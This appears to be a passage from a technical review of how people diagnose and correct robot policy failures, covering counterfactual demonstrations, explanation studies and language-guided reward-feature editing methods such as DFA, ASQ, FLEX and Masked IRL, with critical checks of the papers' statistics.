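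More recent work uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a policy's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, link each feature to the robot's position, movement and surroundings, then strengthen or weaken it to see how the robot's actions change. They also compare successful and failed runs to learn how the features behave before a failure, so their system can raise an alarm during a run and indicate which features were involved. They report that this helps detect and explain failures in simulation and on a physical robot. The method needs access to the policy's internals but no scene editor.

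Interpreting a feature is still difficult. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), switching off features associated with particular events shifted the robot's path 5.37 cm more than switching off random active features. According to the paper, this does not establish that a feature alone produces the behaviour assigned to it. A plausible diagnosis may also not lead to a fix. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, a policy often failed to stack a yellow block on a red one, and three changes to its weights strengthened the internal distinction between yellow and the cube. The policy succeeded in 21 of 64 runs with each change, compared with 28 without any change. The drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

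## What the person needs to know before correcting the robot

### What people get wrong without help

Someone who watches a robot miss a glass mug can see that it failed, but can seldom tell from the run alone which part of the scene was responsible. Before their main user study, Peng and colleagues ran a pilot with five people in the VIMA simulator. In each of five tasks, participants selected the concepts they thought mattered, without seeing counterfactual demonstrations. None of the five people found the right set more often than chance. If the choice covers only the shape and colour of two objects, there are 16 possible sets, so a random guess is right about 6% of the time.

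Two participants named too many concepts. For a task like "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", only the shapes of the two objects matter, but they also selected colours. They said afterwards that they could not tell how an abstract property would affect the robot, so they included everything. The other three named too few. For a task like "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", both the shape and the colour of the destination matter, but they selected only the colour. The destination in front of them was a pan, and they did not imagine a scene that also contained a blue bowl.

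Suppose a repair teaches the policy to ignore every concept the person leaves out. If the person names too many concepts, the policy stays sensitive to the flower's colour and may keep failing with flowers of a new colour. If they name too few, the repair over-corrects by teaching the policy to ignore a concept the task depends on, and the robot may put the object in the blue bowl.

The pilot scored people on identifying which concepts a task depends on, which is not quite the same as identifying what made the robot fail. Someone could know that only shape matters and still not realise that the robot had reacted to colour. An owner needs to get both right, and the main study included questions about both.

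### What DFA's counterfactual demonstrations added

Peng and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 18 to 35 for the main study, only two of whom had worked with machine learning. Each person judged 12 failures of trained, camera-driven policies in simulation, six in VIMA and three in each of two simpler navigation environments, for a total of 240 responses. An object had changed in a third of the tasks, a distractor had appeared in another third, and the rest failed because of something outside the list of concepts, such as an object's location.

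Participants named the cause of the failure and said whether it should matter, given a preference the experimenters had stated. To score a point for a changed object, they had to name both the object and the concept, such as the colour of the goal. They saw only the failed run in the baseline condition, and also saw a counterfactual demonstration of the robot succeeding in the other. Accuracy was higher with the counterfactual in all three environments (p < .001 in each). The gain was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most shapes and colours.

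The demonstrations came from an oracle, so none of the counterfactuals were affected by a clumsy or hesitant demonstrator. A correct counterfactual also nearly shows the answer, because the person only has to spot the difference between two scenes. When the cause was not on the list, there was no counterfactual to show, and its absence may have hinted that "none" was the right response. The study is good evidence that people can interpret a correct counterfactual, but how they would react to a mistaken one is unknown.

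The description of the design is also inconsistent. Peng and colleagues call the study between-subject, meaning each person experiences only one condition. But as they describe the procedure, participants answer the baseline questions, then see a counterfactual and answer again. If the same people answered twice in that order, some of the improvement may come from a second look at the same failure.

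The significance test treats every response as independent, although each person gave several. Suppose two separate groups each answered the six VIMA questions, and each person's answers were correlated at 0.3. The effective number of responses would shrink by a factor of 2.5 (1 + 5 × 0.3), and a p-value that had just reached .001 would rise to about .04. The benefit is probably real, given how directly a counterfactual shows the cause, but the reported p-values overstate the certainty if one person's answers resemble each other.

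Participants were less reliable at judging relevance. When a feature mattered to the user, they judged it correctly 79% of the time and accepted it as irrelevant the other 21%. After such a mistake, DFA would fine-tune the policy on copies of the demonstration with that feature set to every possible value. A robot told to go to the blue object would learn to treat red and blue alike.

An owner who made five such judgements, each with a 79% chance of being right, would make at least one mistake 69% of the time (1 − 0.79⁵). The 79% comes from at most about 80 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 88%. Wrongly calling a feature relevant is the safer mistake, because the robot only keeps failing where it failed before, whereas wrongly calling it irrelevant creates a new fault that may not show until a red and a blue object are side by side.

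### Understanding one failure and understanding the robot

A counterfactual may explain one failure without teaching the person much about the next. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) tested this with 60 people and a simulated car on a motorway. Its method explains a trained policy, without changing it, by searching for a slightly different sequence of actions that would have avoided a crash. One group studied ten crashes with these alternative sequences, while the other learned only which past action had been at fault. Everyone then judged nine new crashes without explanations.

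| | Found the action to change | Found a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the alternative actions | 42.6% | 17.0% |
| Saw only which action was at fault | 42.2% | 18.5% |

The counterfactuals did not significantly change either score, but the people who had seen them were more confident that they understood the car and rated the explanations as more useful. A convincing counterfactual might likewise leave a robot's owner sure of how the robot works, and the owner might then misjudge the next failure. This result is compatible with DFA's, because DFA's participants could see the counterfactual for the failure they were judging, and it altered the appearance of the scene rather than a chain of driving decisions. Still, the driving result suggests that a robot should provide a new explanation for each failure instead of relying on the owner to remember earlier ones.

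*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) found a similar limit with edited images, which helped people understand the strategies of different trained agents but did not help them choose the right agent for a given job. People were also less satisfied with one of the two kinds of edited image than with no explanation, possibly because of the image quality. An edited photograph of a kitchen would have to both look convincing and isolate the right feature.

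### Naming the feature before asking for a demonstration

With DFA, the owner demonstrates the task before learning what the robot got wrong. ASQ, the method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), first tells the person what the robot is unsure about and then asks for more demonstrations. It learns the weights of reward features while the person is still teaching the robot, rather than correcting a camera-driven policy.

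Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. They keep the cup upright every time, but pass the laptop at a different distance in each demonstration. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care and have been too busy with the cup to show it. ASQ models the probability of a demonstrated path τ as

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the path, θᵢ is the weight the person gives this feature, and βᵢ describes how consistently the demonstrations reflect that weight. If βᵢ is zero, the term for feature i disappears whatever the value of θᵢ, so the demonstrations contain no information about how much the person cares about the feature.

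To find such features, ASQ measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this variance with that of simulated demonstrators who did or did not attend to the feature. It then scores every possible set of neglected features (16 sets for four features) and picks the most probable. When the scene contains many objects, a language model first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task. The robot uses a fixed sentence to name the neglected feature and request demonstrations that focus on it.

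Merker and colleagues tested the request with 12 people and a physical Franka arm. They told everyone the four aims in advance: keep the mug upright, stay low over the table, keep away from electronics, and keep away from people. Each person then taught the robot in three ways, in an order that varied between participants. In the first, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In the second, it began by performing the task as it had learned it so far, so that the person could see what was wrong. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, which was always the correct one.

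The team added the new demonstrations to a fixed earlier set, learned a reward from the combined set, and measured how well the highest-scoring paths under this reward met the four aims. On their scale, the gap between the best and worst available paths is 1.

| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Mean change in reward |
|---|---|
| Asked, with no guidance | −0.018 |
| Performed the task first | −0.016 |
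| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |
| Named the uncertain feature, but learned without weighting | −0.017 |

Naming the feature was the only condition that improved the reward. The improvement over the other two conditions was statistically significant (p < .001 for both), but it was about 4% of the available range, and the sample was small (12 people).

The last row of the table shows that weighting accounts for most of the gain. After naming the laptop, ASQ assumes that the new demonstrations are reliable about the laptop and unreliable about everything else (a high β for the laptop and a low β for the other features). It assumes the reverse for the earlier demonstrations. The weight on the laptop then comes mainly from the demonstrations in which the person was thinking about it, while the weight on keeping the cup upright still comes from the earlier ones. Without these assumptions,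 the learner pools all the demonstrations, and the earlier variation in distance to the laptop makes the person seem indifferent to it.

Merker and colleagues argue that only the sentence naming the feature justifies this weighting, because only in that condition does the robot have information about what the person was attending to. Participants' reports support this. After the sentence, they overwhelmingly said they had emphasised the named feature, whereas after watching the robot they often picked the wrong one. But when the team applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. In this experiment, a robot that applied the weights without naming the feature would have gained much of the benefit. The sentence helped more by justifying how the learner weighted the demonstrations than by improving them.

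It also left people unsure what to show. Some responded to "distance to the laptop" by keeping the arm as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than they had before. As a result, the distance to the laptop varied more between people than in the other conditions, and its average hardly changed. People also paid less attention to the remaining features. When the robot asked about distance to people, the spread in distance to the laptop was more than three times as large as with no guidance. This does little harm if the learner discounts those features, but a learner that treats every demonstration as complete would learn the careless behavior too.

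Naming the feature did not make teaching feel easier, as scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the conditions. Five people preferred the sentence naming the feature, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who liked watching said it gave them a specific path to fix, which is a reason to show the failed run as well as name the feature.

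ASQ deals with features the robot has learned too little about, whereas a policy that fails on a glass mug relies on a feature too much. ASQ's filter might even discard the mug's material, because a typical person would call it irrelevant to carrying coffee. The study is still relevant to spurious features because they make demonstrations ambiguous in a similar way. If an owner demonstrates how to pick up a glass mug, the robot can't tell from the recording whether they meant "treat glass like ceramic" or "this is how to handle glass". It can interpret the demonstration correctly only if it and the owner both know which feature the demonstration concerns.

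### Explaining why the robot stopped

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) compared different amounts of explanation for the same failure in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*. Their simulated robot moved objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter by following a plan of named steps, such as detecting, grasping and lifting. When a step failed, the robot stopped, and participants had to choose the cause and the remedy. The robot did not use a learned camera-driven policy, and the explanations did not change the robot.

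Das and colleagues tested how different explanations affect people's judgments of robot failures. Every explanation stated the failed step, for example that the robot could not find the object. Some also gave context, such as that something was hiding the object from view, some gave history, namely the last step the robot had completed, and some gave both. Seventy people took part in five groups, one for each of these four types of explanation and one that received no explanation. Participants judged six failures without help and then twelve more under their group's condition, and the researchers measured how much they improved.

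Explanations with context helped people identify the cause significantly more than explanations that named only the failed step. They also helped people find the remedy, compared with no explanation. Explanations with history helped people do both, compared with no explanation, but the reported comparisons do not show that adding history improves an explanation. The evidence is therefore stronger for telling people why a step failed than for telling them what came before it.

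The explanation with both context and history was the most useful overall, and it also helped with faults inside the robot that leave no visible trace. Reliance on a spurious feature is one such fault. The owner can see that the mug is glass, but nothing in the kitchen shows that the glass caused the policy to fail. A camera-driven policy usually has no list of named steps and no recorded reason for its actions, so a separate diagnosis has to supply the context.

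### How the robot's past performance changes corrections

People's corrections also depend on how well they have seen the robot perform. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised a physical arm as it put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of the placements for half of the participants and in 25% for the others. Participants could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they thought it was going wrong. The experimenters told them that the robot was learning, but it followed preset paths, so the corrections changed neither a policy nor a reward.

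Wang and colleagues report that people failed to correct 11.3% of the weak robot's errors but only 2.8% of the capable robot's. People also interrupted the capable robot in 9.8% of the placements that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the weak one. The team had expected people to trust the capable robot too much and miss its mistakes. They suggest that people instead hold a capable robot to a high standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt.

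However, these figures are inconsistent with the paper's report that 4.1% of uncorrected placements were errors. The weak robot was heading for an error in 48 of its 64 placements, and 11.3% of 48 is about 5.4 missed errors per person. That is 8.5% of all 64 placements, so the share among uncorrected placements should be at least 8.5%. The table compares the reported shares with those calculated from the paper's other rates.

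| Group as labelled | Reported share | Expected share | Expected share if the labels were swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robot (25% success) | 4.1% | 26% | 3.7% |
| Capable robot (75% success) | 7.1% | 1% | 8.6% |

The reported shares are close to what they would be if the two groups' labels had been swapped in the analysis. A swap is not proven, but if one occurred, the results would support the team's original expectation that people overlook the mistakes of a robot they trust. The study is therefore good evidence that a robot's record affects how people correct it, but poor evidence of the direction of that effect.

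A robot should not take silence as approval. In one of two groups, people let about one error in nine pass without comment, and they missed more errors in the first half of the session than in the second. DFA avoids this problem by asking the user after a run whether it succeeded.

The team also varied how clearly the arm's movement revealed its destination. Some paths were short and direct, some exaggerated the movement towards the goal so that an observer could guess it early (*legible* motion), and some initially headed for the wrong hole. The type of motion did not significantly change how accurately people decided whether to intervene. Expressive movement therefore does not look like a substitute for an explanation, although with only ten people per combination of competence and motion, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

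Wang and colleagues also report that people corrected the capable robot earlier in its path when its motion was direct or legible. The analysis treats about 1,950 corrections by 60 people as independent, which the team acknowledges may exaggerate the finding's significance. If the labels were swapped, the direction of this finding may also be wrong.

### What to show, and in what order

No study has tested a complete sequence of information with people correcting a camera-driven robot. The order below is inferred from the separate experiments and uses the glass mug as the example.

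| Step | Example | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay the failed run and ask whether it was a failure | The arm reaches the counter and closes beside the mug | Das and colleagues on history; Wang and colleagues on missed errors |
| 2. Name the suspected feature and its value | "The material of the mug, glass, seems to have caused this" | Das and colleagues on context; Merker and colleagues on naming |
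| 3. Show the run with only that feature changed | The arm picks up a ceramic mug in the same place | Peng and colleagues |
| 4. Ask whether the feature should matter, using a contrasting scene | "If a glass mug and a ceramic mug were both here, would you mind which one you got?" | Peng and colleagues, from the errors people made |
| 5. If another demonstration is needed, say what it should show | "Show how to pick up the glass mug" | Merker and colleagues, from the ambiguous request |

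The failed run comes first because people have no reason to look for a cause until they agree that the robot failed. Naming the feature before showing the edited run tells them where to look, which matters most in a cluttered scene. The question of whether the feature should matter has to follow both, since people cannot answer it until they know which feature it is.

The contrasting scene in step 4 is the least tested item. Three of the five people in DFA's pilot left out relevant concepts because they could not imagine other scenes, and putting a second mug on the table would show them one. It might also catch some of the 21% of cases in which people dismissed a feature that mattered. The wording in step 5 also needs care, because "Show me how to handle glass" would get the same mixture of responses as "distance to the laptop" did.

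DFA can only partly follow this order, because the owner has to give a demonstration after step 1. Step 5 would apply only to any further demonstrations.

### When the explanation is wrong

Explanations of a learned policy are sometimes wrong. For example, DFA's search can find an edit that matches the demonstration by accident. Das and colleagues trained a network to write explanations automatically from the state of the robot and its surroundings. In an office that was not used in training, its explanations were right about 82% of the time, averaged over ten trained versions. The network sometimes confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to others, which need different remedies.

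In a second study with 41 people, these generated explanations helped about as much as handwritten ones. That result is probably optimistic because the team used the best of the ten versions, which it had selected by accuracy in the same set of office scenes. The groups of 12 to 15 people were also too small to detect a small disadvantage.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of wrong explanations more directly in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether a particular stretch contained a peak or a valley. A coloured band marked the stretch that supposedly determined the decision, and participants used it to predict the AI's answer. For some groups, the experimenters moved the band so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the correct stretch.

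People correctly predicted 69% of the answers when the band was fully correct, 62.5% when it was 85% correct, 54.4% at 70%, and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between 100% and 85% correctness could be chance, but at 70% the explanation had lost most of its value, and nobody in the two lowest groups predicted more than 75% of the answers. When asked what the AI was looking for, 14 of the 51 people with correct bands named the right pattern, compared with 2 of the 48 people with the worst ones. Many of the others described a different pattern, so a wrong explanation can leave someone with a definite but false idea of how the system works.

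People also had trouble noticing that they had misunderstood. Their ratings of the explanation were related to their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. The task was deliberately abstract so that participants could not rely on common sense. A robot's owner knows what a mug is and might reject an absurd diagnosis, but a plausible one such as "the glass confused it" could be hard to doubt. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants followed directions from an agent after a warning that some would be wrong. They commonly struggled to reject a direction they knew to be wrong when it seemed to lead the right way.

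The damage from a wrong explanation depends on how the system uses the person's response. Suppose the person neglected the laptop in the first demonstrations, but ASQ names the angle of the cup instead. The new demonstrations will concentrate on the cup's angle, and the weighting will discount what the earlier ones showed about it, even though they showed it well. The learner will also treat the earlier distances to the laptop as reliable and infer that the person doesn't care about it. In simulation, asking about randomly chosen features generally recovered the correct reward more slowly than asking about those ASQ identified.

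DFA is more forgiving, because whether a feature should matter does not depend on whether it caused the failure. If the search wrongly identifies the colour of a bowl beside the mug as the cause, an owner who does not care about the bowl can truthfully say that its colour is irrelevant. The policy learns to ignore the bowl's colour, but the robot still misses the glass mug and the search has to start again. The outcome is worse if the owner cares about the colour, perhaps because the blue bowl is the cat's, but wrongly agrees that it is irrelevant after seeing a convincing run with a red bowl. The robot still cannot pick up the glass mug, and it may also put the cat's food in the wrong bowl.

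## Correcting the robot in words

### What a yes or no cannot express

In DFA, the system Peng and colleagues built, the owner can only answer yes or no when asked whether a feature should matter. If the answer is no, DFA fine-tunes the policy on copies of the demonstration that cover every value of the feature. Otherwise, it uses only the original demonstration.

An owner who would accept a blue or green mug but not a red one cannot accurately call colour either relevant or irrelevant. If they call it irrelevant, the robot learns to fetch red mugs as well. If they call it relevant after demonstrating with a blue mug, the robot learns nothing about green ones. If mugs come in four colours, the owner might accept any combination of the three they did not demonstrate, which makes eight possible preferences (2³). Answering "irrelevant" tells the robot that every colour is acceptable, but answering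 "relevant" rules out only that preference and leaves the other seven.

The owner could answer a separate question about each colour, but VIMA has 81 colours. Even then, the owner could not explain that colour matters only when there are two mugs on the table, or bring up a feature that the search had missed. The owner could express all of this in a sentence, but that would help only if the robot could turn the sentence into a change in behaviour.

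### How FLEX edits a list of features

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which changes a deployed robot's behavior when someone types a correction. FLEX acts on a reward made of named features, not on a camera-driven policy. The robot picks the path with the highest weighted sum of these features, but good weights cannot make up for a bad list of features. The list may lack something the owner cares about, include something the owner does not care about, or describe the right thing too narrowly.

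Suppose the robot is carrying a full cup of coffee, and its list contains only the distance to its goal and the distance to a wooden bowl. The owner types, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) receives the correction, the current list and a written description of the scene, and makes up to three edits.

The model first checks whether the existing features cover the correction. Neither involves the laptop, so it adds distance to the laptop as a feature and writes the code to compute it. It then summarises the correction's purpose, perhaps as protecting electronics from liquid, and broadens any feature that this purpose covers. The scene description lists the laptop as "electronic", so distance to electronic objects replaces distance to the laptop. Finally, the model goes through the features one at a time and masks, or deletes, those the robot no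 longer needs, so it deletes the bowl but keeps the goal.

The order matters because each edit works on the result of the previous one. If FLEX generalised before adding, there would be no laptop feature to broaden, and the new feature would cover only the laptop until another round of editing. Masking comes last so that the model evaluates the features in their final form.

The robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature the sentence identified. FLEX ignores anything the sentence implies about the weights, so "Stay even further away from the laptop" would not make the robot keep a greater distance.

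FLEX gives the language model example code for a distance feature. The feature measures how far the gripper is inside a 40 cm margin around an object at each step of the path, then adds up these distances (taking the simulator's units as metres). If the gripper passes 10 cm from the object for five steps, it is 0.3 m inside the margin each time, so the feature totals 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. When demonstrators always go around the laptop, this feature gets a negative weight, so a higher total makes a path less attractive.

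| Objects on the table | Path | Total, "laptop" feature | Total, "electronics" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Passes the laptop at 10 cm | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Phone | Passes the phone at 10 cm | 0 | 1.5 |
| Laptop and phone, far apart | Passes the phone at 10 cm | 0 | 0.75 |

With the narrow feature, the robot gets no penalty for carrying coffee near a phone. The last row shows a weakness in the example code, which divides the total penalty by the number of matching objects. Putting a laptop at the far end of the table halves the penalty for carrying coffee over the phone, so a robot that also favors short paths might then do it. Adding the penalties instead of averaging them would avoid this.

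### How well the edits worked

The first tests used a nine-by-nine grid. In the kitchen version, the robot had to avoid a stove and a kettle on the way to its goal but could ignore a fridge. The correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove." Seven scenarios covered every combination of the three edits. The tests compared FLEX with three alternatives, all using the same language model. ALGAE, an earlier method, only adds features. Mask-only editing starts with an exhaustive list and deletes from it. Unscaffolded editing asks the model for a complete new list in one step. On the scale below, 1 is the reward of the best possible path and 0 is the reward of the worst.

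| Edits needed | ALGAE | Mask-only | Unscaffolded | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Because the researchers built the scenarios from FLEX's three edits, methods that lacked one of those edits were likely to do badly. The results show that the edits serve different purposes, but not how often real owners would need each one. The comparison with unscaffolded editing, whose scores were erratic, is fairer because that method could make any change.

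ALGAE scored 0.59 when the list needed both adding and masking, possibly because it did not receive the person's correction. The main text describes this baseline as using the person's words, but according to the appendix, its prompts exactly follow the original ALGAE, which takes no typed correction. ALGAE's inability to mask does not easily explain the score, because if it had added the stove, it would have had the same features as in the mask-only scenario, where it scored 0.95.

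The correction itself can also be ambiguous. In the paper's list, three of the seven scenarios start with the same two features, goal and fridge, and the same sentence about the stove, yet each requires different edits. In one, the robot should avoid only the stove, and in another it should avoid every heat source. The sentence fits both, so the right edit must depend on something else, such as what is in the scene.

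The three edits had low error rates when run separately over 105 trials: 8.6% for adding, 5.7% for generalising and 3.8% for masking. If the errors were independent, about 17% of corrections would produce at least one wrong edit, and the chance of at least one in a series of five corrections would be about 61%. A later correction can repair some of these errors, and not every wrong edit changes the path.

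The next tests used series of this length on a simulated Franka arm. In the coffee version, the owner first types "Go near the bowl," wrongly believing that the bowl matters. In the second stage, a laptop appears and the owner asks the robot not to spill on it. In the third, the bowl overlaps the laptop, so the two instructions conflict, and the owner tells the robot to ignore the bowl. In the fourth, a phone overlaps the laptop. The robot avoids both and the owner is satisfied, although the robot may be avoiding only the laptop. If so, the error appears in the last stage, when the phone is alone on the table.

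In the other versions, the arm carried a lit candle near tissues and a bowling ball near a wineglass. The five stages again required all three edits. After each correction, the researchers scored the feature list on every stage, past and future. FLEX reached a high reward after one or two corrections and stayed there, while the alternatives got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

Twelve people then typed corrections of their own. Each used FLEX, ALGAE and mask-only editing, each on a different task, and gave five corrections per task. They watched the arm in simulation because some of the competing methods made it move erratically. The experimenters assigned the preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed participants the path the robot should have taken.

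Participants rated FLEX above ALGAE for task performance (p = .035), understanding their intent (p = .006) and leaving other behaviour intact (p = .047). They also rated it above mask-only editing for understanding their intent (p = .031). Differences in ease of use were not significant. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical Franka arm, and FLEX again reached a high reward. Nobody in the study corrected a physical robot and then saw it improve, or had to work out what the robot should have done.

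### From named features to camera images

FLEX cannot repair the policy that fails on a glass mug. Its robot plans from a description of each object, including its position and properties. A camera-driven policy has no "material" entry for a language model to delete, because its reliance on material is spread across the network's weights. An owner could explain that glass should not matter, but some other method would have to change the network. Even a robot that plans from descriptions needs a vision system to write them, and that system may also rely on spurious features.

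*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) presents LGA, a method that uses a sentence to control what a camera-driven policy sees. LGA works during training. The person describes the task, such as fetching "something to drink water out of", and GPT-4 selects which of VIMA's object types and colours fit the description. A program then sets the pixels of matching objects to one and all other pixels to zero, and the policy learns from demonstrations with these masked images.

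Only the target's silhouette is left, so the background, the distractors and the target's colour all disappear. LGA can also handle "blue or green, but not red". GPT-4 would include blue and green in the list of colours, and a red mug would be removed from the image. But LGA keeps separate lists of objects and colours, so a request for a blue mug or a green bowl would also let a green mug through. FLEX has more trouble with colours. Its instructions to the language model allow only one new feature per correction and forbid features that mix several types of object, so blue and green would probably take two corrections.

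The team trained policies for 13 tasks on 10 to 50 demonstrations and tested each in 20 scenes. Policies with masked images succeeded more often than ordinary imitation learning at every number of demonstrations. They also did better when the objects had new colours or textures or a distractor appeared. In these tests the simulator supplied perfect outlines and names for the objects. On Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, the outlines came from a segmentation program and the names from a captioning program, and most failures came from bad captions. If the captioner did not recognise a glass mug, LGA would erase it from the image and the policy could not locate it.

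### When the instruction is vague or missing

Other methods use language models to get more out of demonstrations. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ALGAE, which learns a reward from demonstrations and a short description of the task. The program compares the person's path with the best path under the current reward, and prompts a language model to name the one missing feature that best explains the difference. The model writes code for this feature, which the program permanently adds to the reward before relearning the weights. The process repeats until the two paths are close.

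On simple grids, ALGAE's paths earned at least 99% of the available reward. With a simulated arm carrying coffee to new places, ALGAE scored 0.90 for the hidden preference about the laptop and between 0.66 and 0.73 for the other three. The paper reports that ALGAE beat the alternatives on every feature, but when the preference was to keep away from a person, a language model that wrote the whole reward did as well (0.67 against 0.66). ALGAE also used the true features to decide when to stop. A robot in a home could not do this, so its owner would have to judge whether the behaviour was right.

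*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) keeps the learned reward and changes how the robot interprets new objects. The person only demonstrates the task, for example by packing a paintbrush. A language model compares the demonstration with paths the person did not choose and infers a purpose, such as packing art supplies. After deployment, the model matches each new object with a training object that serves the same purpose, or labels it a distractor. The robot then scores modelling clay as if it were a paintbrush and ignores a toothbrush.

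Amin and colleagues used more than 50 new objects in simulation to measure how often the reward ranked the better of two paths higher. GIFT improved on the next best method by 7% in two simpler tasks and by 20% in two harder ones. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by name, or by a language model's judgement without the inferred purpose. On a physical Franka arm, GIFT favoured packing the clay when the purpose was art supplies and storing a phone when the purpose was valuables. The method is given the names of objects, so it does not have to identify them from images.

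In *Masked IRL* (2025), Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues combine the two kinds of input during training. Each demonstration comes with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", and the robot learns a reward from 19 numbers that describe the positions and orientations in the scene. A language model marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). Training then minimises

L = L_demo + λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

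averaged over the recorded states. L_demo measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations, r(s) is the reward in state s under the given instruction, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with random noise added to number j. The second term penalises the reward for reacting to irrelevant numbers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero is simpler than penalizing their use, but the demonstrations then can't correct a mistake by the language model. If the model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, zeroing removes that information. With a penalty, the reward can still learn to use the position when the demonstrations clearly show people avoiding the laptop. In simulation, zeroing did poorly with masks from a language model. A reward given the instruction but not a mask needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL.

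People also give vague instructions such as "Stay away", so a second language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and infers what the person was avoiding. It recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time.

| Instruction | Share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified by the model | 71% | 88% |
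| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Hwang and colleagues say clarification improved every measure, but the last column shows a slight fall, which may be chance. That column matters more for safety. Marking too many numbers as relevant leaves the robot with some spurious cues, while missing a relevant one leads to over-correction. With clear instructions, the model never missed one. On a physical arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the gap between the chosen path and the best available path was 45% smaller with Masked IRL than with the reward without masks.

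| Method | What the person provides | What the robot disregards | What changes, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | A demonstration and a yes or no | One concept, whatever its value | Camera-driven policy, after deployment |
| LGA | A task description and demonstrations | Pixels outside the relevant objects | Camera-driven policy, during training |
| ALGAE | Demonstrations and a task description | Nothing | Reward features, during training |
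| Masked IRL | Demonstrations with instructions | Irrelevant positions and orientations | Reward, during training |
| GIFT | Demonstrations | New objects that do not fit the purpose | Inputs to a fixed reward, after deployment |
| FLEX | Typed corrections and demonstrations | Features the model judges irrelevant | Reward features, after deployment |

### Common preferences and personal ones

All of these language-based methods use a language model's common sense to fill gaps in what the person has said or shown. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), a follow-up to LGA, describes this common sense as the key to generalising beyond a user's own commands. Relying on it is also the methods' main weakness. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's common sense agrees with the desired behaviour, and the FLEX paper states that its method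 fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

The experiments show little about how serious this is, because common sense was usually enough to get the right answer, such as keeping coffee away from electronics and candles away from tissues. In LGA's tests, three of the researchers decided which objects counted as, for example, something to drink out of. GIFT's tests treat a diamond ring as valuable and a paper ring as worthless, which is reasonable for most households. But for a parent whose child made the paper ring, GIFT would probably leave the wrong object out of the drawer. It has no measure of confidence that would prompt it to ask.

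Masked IRL offers some evidence that robots can handle unusual preferences when people state them. Its simulated users could want the mug close to or far from several things, or not care about the distance, and they could also care about the mug's orientation. Five features with three options each give 242 preferences (3⁵ − 1), excluding the case where nothing matters. One of these is holding coffee close to a laptop. Even for this preference, the language model only had to identify that the instruction was about the laptop, and the demonstrations showed whether to approach or avoid it.

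The danger is therefore greatest where the model acts on something the person did not mention. When FLEX extends a warning about a laptop to all electronics, an owner who cares only about the laptop gets some needless detours. Masking can do more harm. In the coffee example, the model deleted the bowl even though the owner never mentioned it. If this owner likes the cup to travel over the bowl so that the bowl catches the drips, further demonstrations cannot restore that preference, because the robot learns weights only for features that are still on its list. The owner has to notice the change and type another correction. FLEX shows the model all earlier corrections, which gives some protection to preferences the owner has typed but none to those only demonstrated.

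Average scores can hide this kind of failure. *InterSocialBench* (2026), a benchmark of how companion robots should behave in 210 domestic situations, notes that a model may favour commonly chosen behaviours and still miss the variety of people's choices. It also cautions that a model can fail to predict someone's first choice without doing something they would reject. The needless detour and the deleted bowl differ in this way, but a single reward score does not separate them.

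One remedy is to show people the proposed edits before they take effect. A version of LGA does this by letting the person add or remove items from GPT-4's list. Eighteen participants took significantly less time to check such a list than to write one (p < .001), and the resulting policies performed about as well as those with unchecked lists. The tasks had commonly agreed answers, so the experiment does not show whether people would catch an edit that conflicted with their own unusual preference. For FLEX, the check could be a single line, such as "Avoid all electronics and ignore the bowl?"

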